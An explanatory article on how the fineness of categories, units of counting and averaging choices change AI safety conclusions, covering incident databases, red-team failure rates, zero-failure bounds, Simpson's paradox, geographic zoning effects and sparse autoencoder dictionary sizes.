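# How the Granularity of Categories Changes AI Safety Conclusions

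## Categories, units of counting and the conclusions drawn from them

The granularity of categories is how finely a researcher divides the things under study, and in AI safety research it can change which conclusion the same data support. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched a public database for incidents in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The matching entries rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the estimated number of harms they describe rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. If composite news stories and reports of safety tests are excluded, the individual cases only tripled, from two to six.

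The three figures come from the same records and do not contradict one another. One entry may concern a single suicide, while another may report a company's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so the number of entries and the number of harms can grow at very different rates. Researchers elsewhere in the field make similar choices about how many features to look for inside a model, how many kinds of harm to test for, and which evaluation tasks to treat as variants of one another.

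### Partitions and units of counting

A *partition* is a division of a set into categories that do not overlap and leave nothing out. For example, a tester partitions six prompts (the texts that users give a language model) by putting each one into exactly one of three folders. Guidance from the UN Statistics Division (2022) sets the same standard for official statistics, requiring the categories at each level of a classification to be mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive. *Splitting* a category means dividing it into smaller ones, and *merging* categories means joining them into a larger one.

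Many classifications consist of nested partitions. Eurostat's *Crime and criminal justice statistics* (2024) explains a crime classification in which theft of a motorized land vehicle falls under theft of motorized vehicles and their parts, which falls under theft, and then under acts against property. Harm taxonomies, the structured lists of kinds of harm that safety testers use, are often nested too. *aiXamine* (2026), a test suite for language models, covers broad areas such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and 215 finer categories, including topics, programming languages and types of attack.

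Strictly, one partition is finer than another only if each of its categories lies wholly inside a category of the other, as the four suits of a card deck lie inside the two colours. A list of eight topics has more categories than a list of three attack techniques but is not finer, because a prompt on any topic can use any technique. Switching from one list to the other regroups the prompts without splitting or merging the existing categories.

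The *unit of counting* is whatever the researcher counts as one, such as a prompt, a task, an event, a person harmed or a conversation. Criminologists have long known how much this choice matters. Eurostat notes that when two people are killed in one incident, police may record one offence with two victims. *Measuring the Influence of Statistical Counting Rules on Cross-National Differences* (Aebi, 2008) compares the rules of 40 European countries. When a gang of ten robs a bank, most countries count one offence, while Greece, Hungary, Romania and Switzerland count ten. If a thief also damages property and kills someone, police in 18 countries record only the homicide, and police in 21 others record three offences.

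Choosing a unit of counting amounts to choosing a partition. Suppose an analyst starts from a list of individual harms. To count events, the analyst groups the harms that belong to the same event and counts the groups. This partition is coarser than the one used to count harms, which puts each harm in its own group and is therefore the finest possible.

Tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, raise the same question about failures. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts these tests by whether they score a single action (such as calling the attacker's tool), the outcome of a whole task, a pattern of behaviour over many scenarios, or an underlying disposition. These differences are one reason two benchmarks, or standard tests, can disagree about the same risk. Only some of them are differences in granularity.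 Actions add up to tasks, and results on many tasks add up to a pattern, but a disposition to scheme if given the power to do so is more than a collection of past actions, so a test for it measures something different.

### Fineness, boundaries and inclusion

Anyone who makes a set of categories must choose how finely to divide the items, where to draw the lines at that level of fineness, and which items to include. Granularity is only the first of these choices, but it is easy to mistake the effects of the other two for effects of granularity.

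Even after the number of categories is fixed, there can be many ways to draw their boundaries. The six prompts can be partitioned in 203 ways, and 90 of those have exactly three categories, so a tester who has decided on three folders still has 90 ways to fill them. Geographers found the same distinction when they grouped census data into districts. Their statistics could change because the districts became larger, which they call the scale effect, or because someone redrew districts of the same size, which they call the zoning effect. In the self-harm records, an analyst who wants two groups of cases could separate deaths from everything else, or physical harm from suicidal thoughts. People who injured themselves and survived would be grouped with suicidal thoughts in the first split and with deaths in the second.

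Inclusion rules determine which cases are in the set before anyone divides it. In the self-harm example, the gap between database entries and harms comes from how finely the cases are divided. The tripling of individual cases also depends on inclusion, because that count leaves out the composite stories and safety tests. Aebi describes a similar effect in crime figures. Some countries record a theft when someone reports it, while others wait until the police finish investigating and so leave out reports of thefts that never happened.

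Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classed 170 as tests of predefined risks that researchers already understand. Splitting the categories of such a test more finely would not make it cover a risk it leaves out.

The number of categories and the boundaries between them tend to change together, because splitting a category requires deciding where to draw the new boundary. To isolate the effect of granularity on a result, an analyst has to keep the same items, split or merge existing categories, and leave the other boundaries unchanged. If the items or other boundaries also change, the analyst needs to say so, because the difference in the result may have little to do with granularity.

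### When a choice of categories is arbitrary

In the sense that matters for granularity, the choice of a partition is arbitrary when several partitions serve the stated purpose equally well and nothing about the subject is a reason to prefer one of them. Calling a choice arbitrary in this sense does not imply that it was made carelessly.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, develop a similar idea for psychology, where researchers sometimes repeat an analysis under many alternative settings to see whether the result survives. They treat the choice between alternatives as arbitrary only when there is good reason to think that the alternatives measure the intended concept about equally well, estimate the same effect, and do so with similar precision. If one alternative is better justified, researchers should normally use it. If nobody knows whether one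 is better, researchers should examine the alternatives separately and treat the exercise as exploratory. A tester who does not know which of two harm lists better matches the real dangers can easily mistake that uncertainty for evidence that the lists match them equally well.

The condition about precision is hard for categories to meet. A finer partition usually puts fewer trials in each category, which makes the results for single categories noisier, so a coarse and a fine partition will rarely be equivalent in every respect. Whether the choice between them is arbitrary can therefore be judged only for a given purpose. Sets of 10 and 12 categories may describe a model's overall record equally well but not be equally good for finding its weakest point.

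The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reports that most philosophical theories of convention hold that there are alternatives which are in some sense equally good, and that the nature of things does not determine the choice among them. Driving on the right in the United States is a familiar example. Counting a double murder as one offence is much the same kind of choice, settled by agreement. Once everyone follows the rule, figures from different places become comparable, which gives a statistician a good reason to follow it too. But the count still depends on the rule, and would be higher if statisticians had agreed to count victims.

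In other cases, the purpose of the count determines which categories to use. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report "serious incidents" to national authorities. A provider checking its compliance has to count by the legal definition, even though, as Mengesha and colleagues complain, that definition excludes many harms that are serious in the ordinary sense. Having separate safeguards can also determine the categories. If a company has one filter against requests about weapons and another against encouragement of self-harm, it needs a failure rate for each, because its engineers could not tell from a merged rate which filter to repair. A purpose may determine only some of the divisions between categories. Having two filters is a reason to count weapons and self-harm separately, but it doesn't determine how many kinds of weapon to distinguish.

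### The conclusions that rest on categories

Safety researchers draw six kinds of conclusion from categories. The examples are invented:

- A count: "The database gained 40 incidents of chatbot-related self-harm this year."
- A rate: "The model produced harmful output in 3% of test conversations."
- A worst category: "The model fails most often on requests about weapons."
- A ranking: "Model A is safer than model B."
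- A trend: "Fraud with cloned voices is increasing."
- A claim of absence: "The testers found no case in which the model helped with a biological weapon."

Which category is worst depends on how the categories are drawn. Calculating a rate requires a unit for counting failures and a unit for counting opportunities to fail. Mengesha and colleagues ask analysts to specify both in a single question that states who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which countable harm is of interest, and over what period. In their own question about self-harm, they count conversations, although one user can have many. Counting users would be equally legitimate and would give a different answer.

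Whether testers can claim that a failure is absent depends on how widely and how often they looked for it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets out which claims a laboratory can make from a given amount of testing, and the amount needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. The paper also distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding the harm more generally. A model may refuse one version of a request and comply with another that means the same thing. Finding zero failures therefore supports a claim about the wordings tested, but a claim about the whole category of harm needs evidence from other wordings and other kinds of attack.

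### Red teaming, sparse autoencoders, time horizons and incident databases

In *red teaming*, people or programs act as adversaries and try to draw harmful output or behaviour from an AI system, usually so that its developers can fix weaknesses before real adversaries find them. The usual summary is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a judge scores as having produced harmful output. The judge may be a person or another model, and an attempt may be one prompt or a long conversation. Yu and colleagues found a similar pass-or-fail form in most of the benchmarks they reviewed, and they warn against reading such a figure as the probability that a system is unsafe, since it records only how the system responded to specific prompts.

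A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for studying the inside of a language model. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret directly. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct each list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many items at once. Each item is called a *latent*, and researchers try to match it to a concept by looking at the texts on which it is active. They choose the number of latents, called the *dictionary size*, before training.

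Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate the choice of dictionary size with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might hold six latents, one for each colour and shape, and would need two to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary might hold nine, one for each coloured shape, and would need only one. Only the larger dictionary partitions the coloured shapes, because in the smaller one a blue square counts as both blue and square. Leask and colleagues call the choice subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes and see which suits the task.

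A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. At 50%, a model with a time horizon of one hour should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. To estimate the time horizon, evaluators time skilled people on a collection of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human working time. Evaluators may group closely similar tasks into *task families*, whose breadth is a choice of granularity, and treat the tasks in each family as partly redundant so that twenty versions of one puzzle do not outweigh everything else.

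An *incident database* is a collection of reports of harm, or near harm, in which AI systems played a part. Two of the best known compile their entries differently. Contributors to the AI Incident Database, the source of the self-harm entries described earlier, submit news articles and other documents, which human editors sort into incidents. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses language models to label clusters of news articles as incidents, as hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident), or as unrelated. The OECD defines an incident as either a single event or a series of events, so the definition alone doesn't determine how many entries a long-running story should have. Both databases rely mainly on the news, which, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, captures a fraction of all AI harms and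 favours sudden, dramatic events with coverage in English.

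## How splitting or merging categories changes a result

Splitting or merging categories can change a result even when every prompt, response and judgement stays the same. Some of these changes come from arithmetic alone, and others come from chance, because smaller categories hold fewer trials. An analyst can work out both kinds without running a new test.

### Pooled rates and category averages

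Suppose testers give two models the same 1,000 prompts, 900 about fraud and 100 about weapons. Model A does better on fraud, and model B does better on weapons.

| | Fraud (900 prompts) | Weapons (100 prompts) | Pooled rate | Category average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 failures (2%) | 20 failures (20%) | 3.8% | 11% |
| Model B | 45 failures (5%) | 5 failures (5%) | 5% | 5% |

The *pooled rate*, or micro-average, is all failures divided by all trials, ignoring categories. The *category average*, or macro-average, is the mean of the categories' own failure rates, each category weighing the same. Suppose there are K categories, and category k has nₖ trials, fₖ failures and a failure rate rₖ = fₖ / nₖ. Then:

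- pooled rate = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)
- category average = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

Model A looks safer by the pooled rate, and model B looks safer by the category average.

Now suppose the testers split fraud into nine kinds with 100 prompts each, and that A fails 2 prompts of each kind while B fails 5. The pooled rates don't change, but A's category average falls from 11% to (9 × 2% + 20%) / 10 = 3.8%, while B's remains 5%, so A now looks safer by both measures. If the testers split fraud into m equal kinds, A's category average is (2m + 20) / (m + 1) per cent, which equals B's 5% when m is five. By this measure, B looks safer with fewer than five kinds of fraud, and A looks safer with more than five. If the testers have no reason to prefer four kinds to six, an arbitrary choice decides which model looks safer.

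A's average falls in this example because each new fraud category adds another low rate to the mean. Splitting weapons into four equal parts instead would raise the average to 16.4%. Splitting fraud can also raise it if the failures are concentrated in one type of fraud. Suppose 50 of the fraud prompts concern romance scams and account for 10 of A's 18 fraud failures. If romance scams become a separate category, A's failure rates are 20% for romance scams, 0.9% for other fraud and 20% for weapons, and the average rises to 13.6%.

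The pooled rate is also an average of the category rates, but it weights each category by its share of the trials. If N is the total number of trials, the gap between the two measures is:

pooled rate − category average = the sum over all categories of (nₖ / N − 1 / K) × rₖ

The gap is zero whenever size and failure rate are uncorrelated across the categories, for example when all the categories are the same size or all have the same failure rate. For model A the correlation is strong, because the large category has the low rate.

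The pooled rate is the chance of failure on a prompt drawn at random from the test set. The category average is the chance of failure on a prompt drawn at random from a randomly chosen category. Neither is the chance that a real user's request leads to a failure, unless the weight given to each category matches how often users ask about it. A category average makes sense when there is a reason to count the categories equally, but splitting fraud into nine categories and leaving weapons as one gives fraud nine-tenths of the weight, which the tester may not have intended.

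The tester can avoid this by fixing the weights before splitting. If fraud keeps half of the total weight and its nine kinds share that half in proportion to how many prompts each has, A's average stays at 11% no matter how finely the tester divides fraud.

### Results that stay the same

Splitting a category divides its failures and trials among smaller categories. The total number of failures and the pooled failure rate therefore stay the same, provided that each item belongs to exactly one category and the items, their weights and the unit of counting do not change.

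These conditions are easy to break. If a prompt about selling fake weapons permits falls under both fraud and weapons, adding up the categories counts it twice. Adding up the number of affected users in each category similarly double-counts a user who meets one failure about fraud and another about weapons.

In practice the list of categories often determines how many prompts testers write, so a finer list can also change the pooled rate. Suppose the testers split weapons into five kinds and write 400 more prompts so that each kind has 100. If the models' failure rates on weapons prompts stay the same, A now fails 118 of 1,400 prompts, or 8.4%, and B fails 70, or 5%. The ranking by pooled rate has reversed because the split added weapons prompts.

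### When the choice of average hardly matters

When two models take the same prompts, their ranking can reverse only if each is better in at least one category. If A has a lower failure rate than B in every category, A ranks ahead under any weights applied to both models, and still does after any of those categories are merged. Splitting the categories further might reveal one in which B is better.

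A genomics benchmark shows that the choice of categories can matter little when many models differ widely in overall quality. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared 40 models trained on genetic sequences, using 100 tasks in 13 categories. Two categories contain a single task each, while the two largest contain 30 and 22. The paper first averaged each model's scores over all 100 tasks, which treats every task as its own category. It then averaged the scores within each of the 13 categories and took the mean of those averages.

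The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 means the same order. On average, a model's score moved by 0.009, on a scale where 0 is chance performance and 1 is perfect. The best model scored about 0.6. The largest shift was 0.044, for a model trained only on the DNA of prokaryotes (organisms such as bacteria, whose cells have no nucleus). That model's performance varied widely across the categories.

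The rank correlation covers all 40 models, and it is high partly because the strong and weak models are far apart. The same five models came top both times, though two of them swapped places. The overall ranking was stable, but results differed widely between categories. The model that won the most tasks won only 20 of the 100, and a model with a middling overall rank led three categories. Ledneva and colleagues advise users to choose a model by its results in the relevant category.

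### When testers find no failures

After a test with no failures, the natural question is how high the true failure rate could still be. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

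upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 1% for 300 trials in one category. If the testers divide the same trials into 30 categories of 10, the bound for each is about 26%.

Both figures are correct. The 1% bound is for the whole mix of prompts, so the failure rate in one category could be much higher. If the model failed 26% of the time in one category and never in the other twenty-nine, its failure rate over the mix would still be below 0.9%. The test therefore supports the claim that the model fails on less than about 1% of prompts like these taken together, but not that it fails on less than 1% in each category. To support that second claim, the testers would need 299 trials without a failure in each category, or 8,970 in all.

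The 26% bound holds for all thirty categories at once. If any one of them had a true failure rate above 26%, the chance of seeing no failures in the whole test would be below 5%.

Testers can get tighter bounds from the same data if they assume that the categories are similar, as in partial pooling, which estimates each category's rate partly from the others. If the categories are less alike than assumed, the bounds may be wrong. The formula itself assumes that the trials are independent random draws from the kind of prompt the claim is about. Ten wordings of one request may all succeed or fail together, in which case they count for little more than one trial, and the bound after one clean trial is 95%.

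### The worst category

A category's failure rate is a weighted average of the rates of its parts, so at least one part must have a rate as high as the whole. Splitting a category can therefore raise the highest observed failure rate but never lower it.

Some of the increase may be noise. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time on every kind of prompt, so it has no weak point. The testers run 1,000 prompts in 50 categories of 20 and flag any category in which the model fails on more than 5%, which takes at least two failures. The chance of two or more failures in 20 trials is 1 − 0.98^20 − 20 × 0.02 × 0.98^19, or about 6%. The chance that at least one of the 50 categories is flagged is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%.

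On average, the testers would flag three categories in such a test, all of them false alarms. There is also a 30% chance that at least one category would have a measured failure rate of 15% or more. With ten categories of 100 prompts, the chance of any false alarm falls to about 14%, and with a single category of 1,000 it is negligible. Statistical corrections for many comparisons can reduce false alarms, but they also make testers miss more real weaknesses.

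Mapmakers face the same difficulty. Openshaw and Alvanides, in *Designing Zoning Systems for representation of socio-economic data*, note that an unemployment rate of 15% is much more precise for an area with 10,000 people in the labour force than for one with 100, and that small areas produce extreme rates more easily. To address this, they merged 2,315 small census districts in the Leeds and Bradford area of England into 63 zones, each with about 8,700 people in the labour force. The new map also showed one or two areas of high unemployment that were not visible on maps of the census districts or local wards.

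Merging categories can also hide a real weakness. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) looked for hidden differences in how well five risk scores performed, using records of 418,000 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department. Doctors can use these scores to predict whether a patient will need a hospital bed, will die or need intensive care, or will return within three days. Patients had described themselves with a broad label such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian - Chinese". The researchers measured the scores' performance in four coarse racial groups, and then in 26 narrower groups within them.

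The coarse groups hid much of the variation in prediction quality. Brazilian patients, whom the hospital's coding places in the White group, received worse predictions than White patients as a whole for all three outcomes. Measuring performance in four ways for each outcome gave 12 comparisons. In nine of them, the typical variation among granular groups inside a coarse group was larger than the variation between the coarse groups, and in some cases more than twice as large.

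Small groups would produce some of this variation by chance, so Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis after shrinking the coarse groups to the average size of the granular ones. The same nine comparisons came out the same way. They also had far more data per category than the example with 50 prompt categories. The smallest granular group, Korean patients, had 774 visits.

Their measure of variation gives each granular group the same weight, whatever its size. This is useful for checking whether the scores work badly for any group, but it does not describe the typical patient. About 92% of White patients gave no narrower label, and the researchers treated them as one granular group, so most of the differences they found within the White group concern the remaining 8% or so.

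### Simpson's paradox

A model can have a lower failure rate than its rival in every category and still have a higher pooled rate. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every subgroup reverses when someone combines them. Take two more imaginary models, each with 1,000 conversations:

| | Short conversations | Long conversations | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
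| Model C | 1 failure in 100 (1%) | 180 failures in 900 (20%) | 18.1% |
| Model D | 18 failures in 900 (2%) | 30 failures in 100 (30%) | 4.8% |

Model C fails less often than model D in both short and long conversations, yet its pooled failure rate is nearly four times as high. Both models fail far more often in long conversations, which make up 90% of C's total but only 10% of D's. This reversal could not happen with models A and B, because they received the same prompts and so had the same mix of categories.

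Whether to compare the models within categories or overall depends on why their mixes of conversations differ. If they differ only because model C's testers chose to run more long conversations, it is fairer to compare the models within each category or to give both the same mix. When short and long conversations each get half the weight, C's failure rate is 10.5% and D's is 16%.

Suppose instead that the figures come from ordinary use, that the company assigned users to the models at random, and that C's conversations are long because C tends to keep people talking. Conversation length is then partly a result of how the model behaves, so comparing only conversations of similar length would leave out one of the ways C leads to more failures. An analyst who wants to know which model produces fewer failures per conversation should use the pooled rates and prefer D.

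The numbers are the same in both stories, so the analyst cannot choose the right level from the table alone and has to find out why the conversations became long. Always using the finest available categories does not solve the problem, because those categories may depend on the model's behaviour, and a further division, such as by topic, could reverse the comparison again.

Trends can reverse in the same way. If the row for D were a model's record last year and the row for C its record this year, the failure rate would have fallen in both categories while the overall rate almost quadrupled.

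### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers have studied many of these effects as the *modifiable areal unit problem*. Areal units are the districts, postcodes or census tracts into which researchers group data about people or places, and they are modifiable because their boundaries could be different. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004) traces the observation to Gehlke and Biehl in 1934 and the name to Openshaw and Taylor in 1979.

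Openshaw's best-known demonstration used the 99 counties of Iowa. Across the counties, the Republican share of the 1968 presidential vote correlated at 0.35 with the share of people over 65. Openshaw merged the counties into larger zones in thousands of different ways and recalculated the correlation each time. It varied substantially, even among maps with the same number of zones.

Wong illustrates the scale effect with Washington, D.C., which the 2000 census divided into 188 tracts and 433 smaller block groups. The correlation between the number of white residents and the number of elderly residents was 0.28 across block groups and 0.32 across tracts. Merging block groups into tracts averages out some of the differences between neighbouring block groups, which tends to raise correlations.

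*Problems of Scale and Zoning* (Mennis, 2019) illustrates the zoning effect with ten points on a map. One way of dividing the map into four zones gives counts of two, two, three and three points, while another gives four, four, two and none. The points would look evenly spread on the first map, with slightly more in the west, and clustered in the north and south on the second.

The Washington figures also show the difference between a pooled rate and a category average in real data. In the city as a whole, 69.2% of residents were non-white. That figure does not depend on how anyone divides the city, but the average of the districts' own percentages does:

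| Division of Washington, D.C. | Average non-white share | Average elderly share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 69.2% | 12.2% |
| Census tracts (188) | 72.4% | 12.0% |
| Block groups (433) | 71.8% | 13.1% |
| Zip codes (27) | 56.1% | 11.5% |

Splitting the tracts into block groups changed the average non-white share by less than one percentage point, while switching from tracts to zip codes changed it by 16 points. Wong classifies the second change as a zoning effect, but the switch also reduces the number of units from 188 to 27, so the coarser scale may contribute too. The elderly share barely changed under any division. A partition that distorts one statistic may therefore have little effect on another, even in the same data.

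Openshaw and Alvanides consider the effects of scale well known but argue that researchers tend to overlook the choice of which small units to group together. Even after deciding to merge 1,000 small zones into 10 large ones, a researcher can group them in about 10^993 ways if the large zones need not be in one piece. Geographers usually require each large zone to be in one piece, which rules out most of these groupings. A tester who sorts prompts into kinds of harm has no such constraint, and only the meaning of the prompts limits which groupings are sensible.

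A result that appears at one scale and disappears at another may still be real. Mennis suggests that it can indicate the scale at which the underlying process operates, but warns that chance alone can also produce significant results at some scales. Model A's high failure rate on romance scams disappears when the tester merges them with other fraud. If the rate stayed high on new prompts, the developers would know where to look for the fault.

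### How each kind of conclusion responds to splitting

The table applies when the items, their weights in any pooled figure and the unit of counting stay fixed. Merging has the opposite effects.

| Conclusion | What stays the same | What can change | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | The total number of items | The number of categories with at least one failure, which can only rise or stay level | Low for totals, high for counts of categories |
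| Rate | The pooled rate | The category average, which can rise or fall | None for the pooled rate, often high for the category average |
| Worst category | Nothing in general | The highest observed rate, which can only rise or stay level, and the risk of false alarms, which grows as categories shrink | High |
| Ranking | The order by pooled rate | The order by category average, if each model is better in some category | None for the pooled rate, low to high for the category average |
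| Trend | The trend in the total or pooled rate | The trends within categories, which become noisier and can run against the overall trend | Low overall, high within categories |
| Claim of absence | The finding of zero failures and the bound for the whole mix | The bound for each category, which rises as its number of trials falls | Low for the whole mix, high for each category |

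## Choosing a dictionary size for sparse autoencoders

One piece of text can activate dozens of a sparse autoencoder's latents, so the latents overlap. A larger dictionary is seldom a strictly finer version of a smaller one. Enlarging the dictionary may split a latent into narrower ones, add latents for information that the smaller dictionary missed, or combine two concepts in a single latent. Researchers who count latents, or search for a dangerous one, need to know which of these changes have occurred.

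### Why training does not settle the size

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders, give these equations for the basic design:

- Encoder: h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)
- Decoder: x̂ = W_D h + b_D
- Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the list of activations from the language model, and h contains one number for each latent, its strength. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a latent with strength zero is inactive. Each column of the matrix W_D is one latent's *direction*, a list of numbers as long as x. To produce the reconstruction x̂, the decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its strength, then sums the results and a fixed offset, b_D.

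Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce a loss, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty is the total strength of the active latents multiplied by λ, a number the researcher sets. Training normally keeps every direction at length one, because otherwise it could shrink the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long. Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on an input.

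The dictionary size is the number of entries in h, and the loss has no term for it. An inactive latent adds nothing to the penalty, so the best achievable loss can only fall or stay level as the dictionary grows. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, point out that a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own latent. Such a dictionary would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining anything about them. The researcher therefore has to choose the size using criteria other than the loss.

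The penalty can favour the larger dictionary, as it does in the imaginary network with three colours and three shapes. Suppose that the directions for blue and square have length one and are at right angles to each other, and that the activation for a blue square is their sum. Both dictionaries reconstruct this activation exactly. The dictionary with six latents activates "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2. The dictionary with nine latents activates only "blue square". That latent's direction is the same sum scaled down to length one, so its strength must be √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41, or 29% lower.

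The network is the same in both cases, and it represents colour and shape separately. The nine latents are sparser but not more fundamental, because each is a sum of two directions the network already had. The smaller dictionary has one latent that involves blue, and the larger has three.

### Feature splitting

*Feature splitting* occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. The standard example comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023), which describes a latent active on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

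Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, that has one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lower-case l. Together the two identify words starting with L much better than either does alone. Both latents are easy to find, and whether one latent or two is better depends on the researcher's purpose.

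When a larger dictionary splits one latent into several narrower ones, the split may reflect only the training objective, rather than a finer distinction in the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that shows how this can happen. The data came from two clouds of random points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. Yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two, for every penalty weight up to about 7. To show that the model itself uses the finer distinction, a researcher would have to change the narrower latents one at a time and find different effects on the model's behaviour.

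### Stitching and meta-dictionaries

If a model had natural units, there might be a right dictionary size, one that recovers them. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit is made of smaller ones. They tested completeness and atomicity with two new methods.

For the first test, they trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They also used two existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. In their method, *stitching*, they insert latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it a *novel latent*. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the stitched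 version includes it twice. They call this a *reconstruction latent* because it can replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

Testing every combination would take too much computing, so the researchers sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, a latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest one.

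One of the 657 latents is active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's average error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error rises half as much on such text. The smaller dictionary evidently leaves something out. The average over all 657 latents shows a similar pattern.

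Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues tested whether latents in large dictionaries are combinations by training a *meta-dictionary*, a sparse autoencoder that learns to rebuild the directions of another dictionary's latents. Their meta-dictionary had 2,304 items and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

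Many of the decompositions are easy to interpret. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into items for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. To test whether such descriptions are informative, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of one latent's items and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The items also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary with about as many latents as there were items, which suggests that large dictionaries partly recombine what smaller ones contain.

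This is good evidence that a smaller dictionary can be incomplete and that a latent in a larger one need not be atomic, but it is weaker evidence about the model's own units. Shi and colleagues note that similarity varies continuously, so the number of novel latents depends on the cut-off (for Gemma, Leask and colleagues used 0.4). The meta-dictionary leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, and describing directions with it does not show whether the model uses the parts. Leask and colleagues studied two small models and no very large dictionaries, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

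### Feature absorption

Splitting replaces one latent with several. *Feature absorption* is harder to notice because the general latent remains and appears to work. But it stays inactive in some cases where a more specific latent activates instead.

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with four artificial features, each with its own direction. When the features occurred independently, a sparse autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then let a specific feature occur only when a general one was present, just as a word can be "short" only if it starts with S. The general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%.

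Suppose the autoencoder gives each of these two features its own latent. The general latent is active in 25% of inputs and the specific latent in 5%, so at strength 1 their average penalty is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. The autoencoder can lower this penalty by adding the general direction to the specific latent. The specific latent then reconstructs those 5% of inputs by itself, at strength √2, and the general latent can stay inactive there. The penalty falls to 0.20 + 0.05 × √2, or about 0.27, and the reconstruction is still exact.

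The trained autoencoder learned this second arrangement. A detector built on its general latent would miss a fifth of the inputs that contain the general feature, and the missed inputs would all be of the same specific kind.

The researchers then looked for absorption in real dictionaries, using the first letters of words because the correct answers are known. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to mark words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of S-words it detects with the share of its detections that are correct, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive on "short", and a latent specific to that word was active instead.

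The "short" latent's direction had only a small "starts with S" component, but the latent was active at about five times the strength, so its contribution was similar. Setting this latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before setting it to zero, the effect was no longer significant. The model had therefore used the first-letter information even though the latent that seemed to track it did not show this.

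Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Across their sweep, average absorption rates reached about 0.35, measured as a share of the words whose first letter a *probe* identified correctly. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations with labelled examples.

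Karvonen and colleagues later compared seven designs at sizes of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Shi and colleagues report that, in this comparison, every design had better reconstruction and a better automated interpretability score at the largest size than at the smallest. Absorption got worse for every design except the nested dictionaries discussed below. A researcher who chose a size by reconstruction and interpretability, the two most common measures of quality, would therefore favour the sizes with the most absorption.

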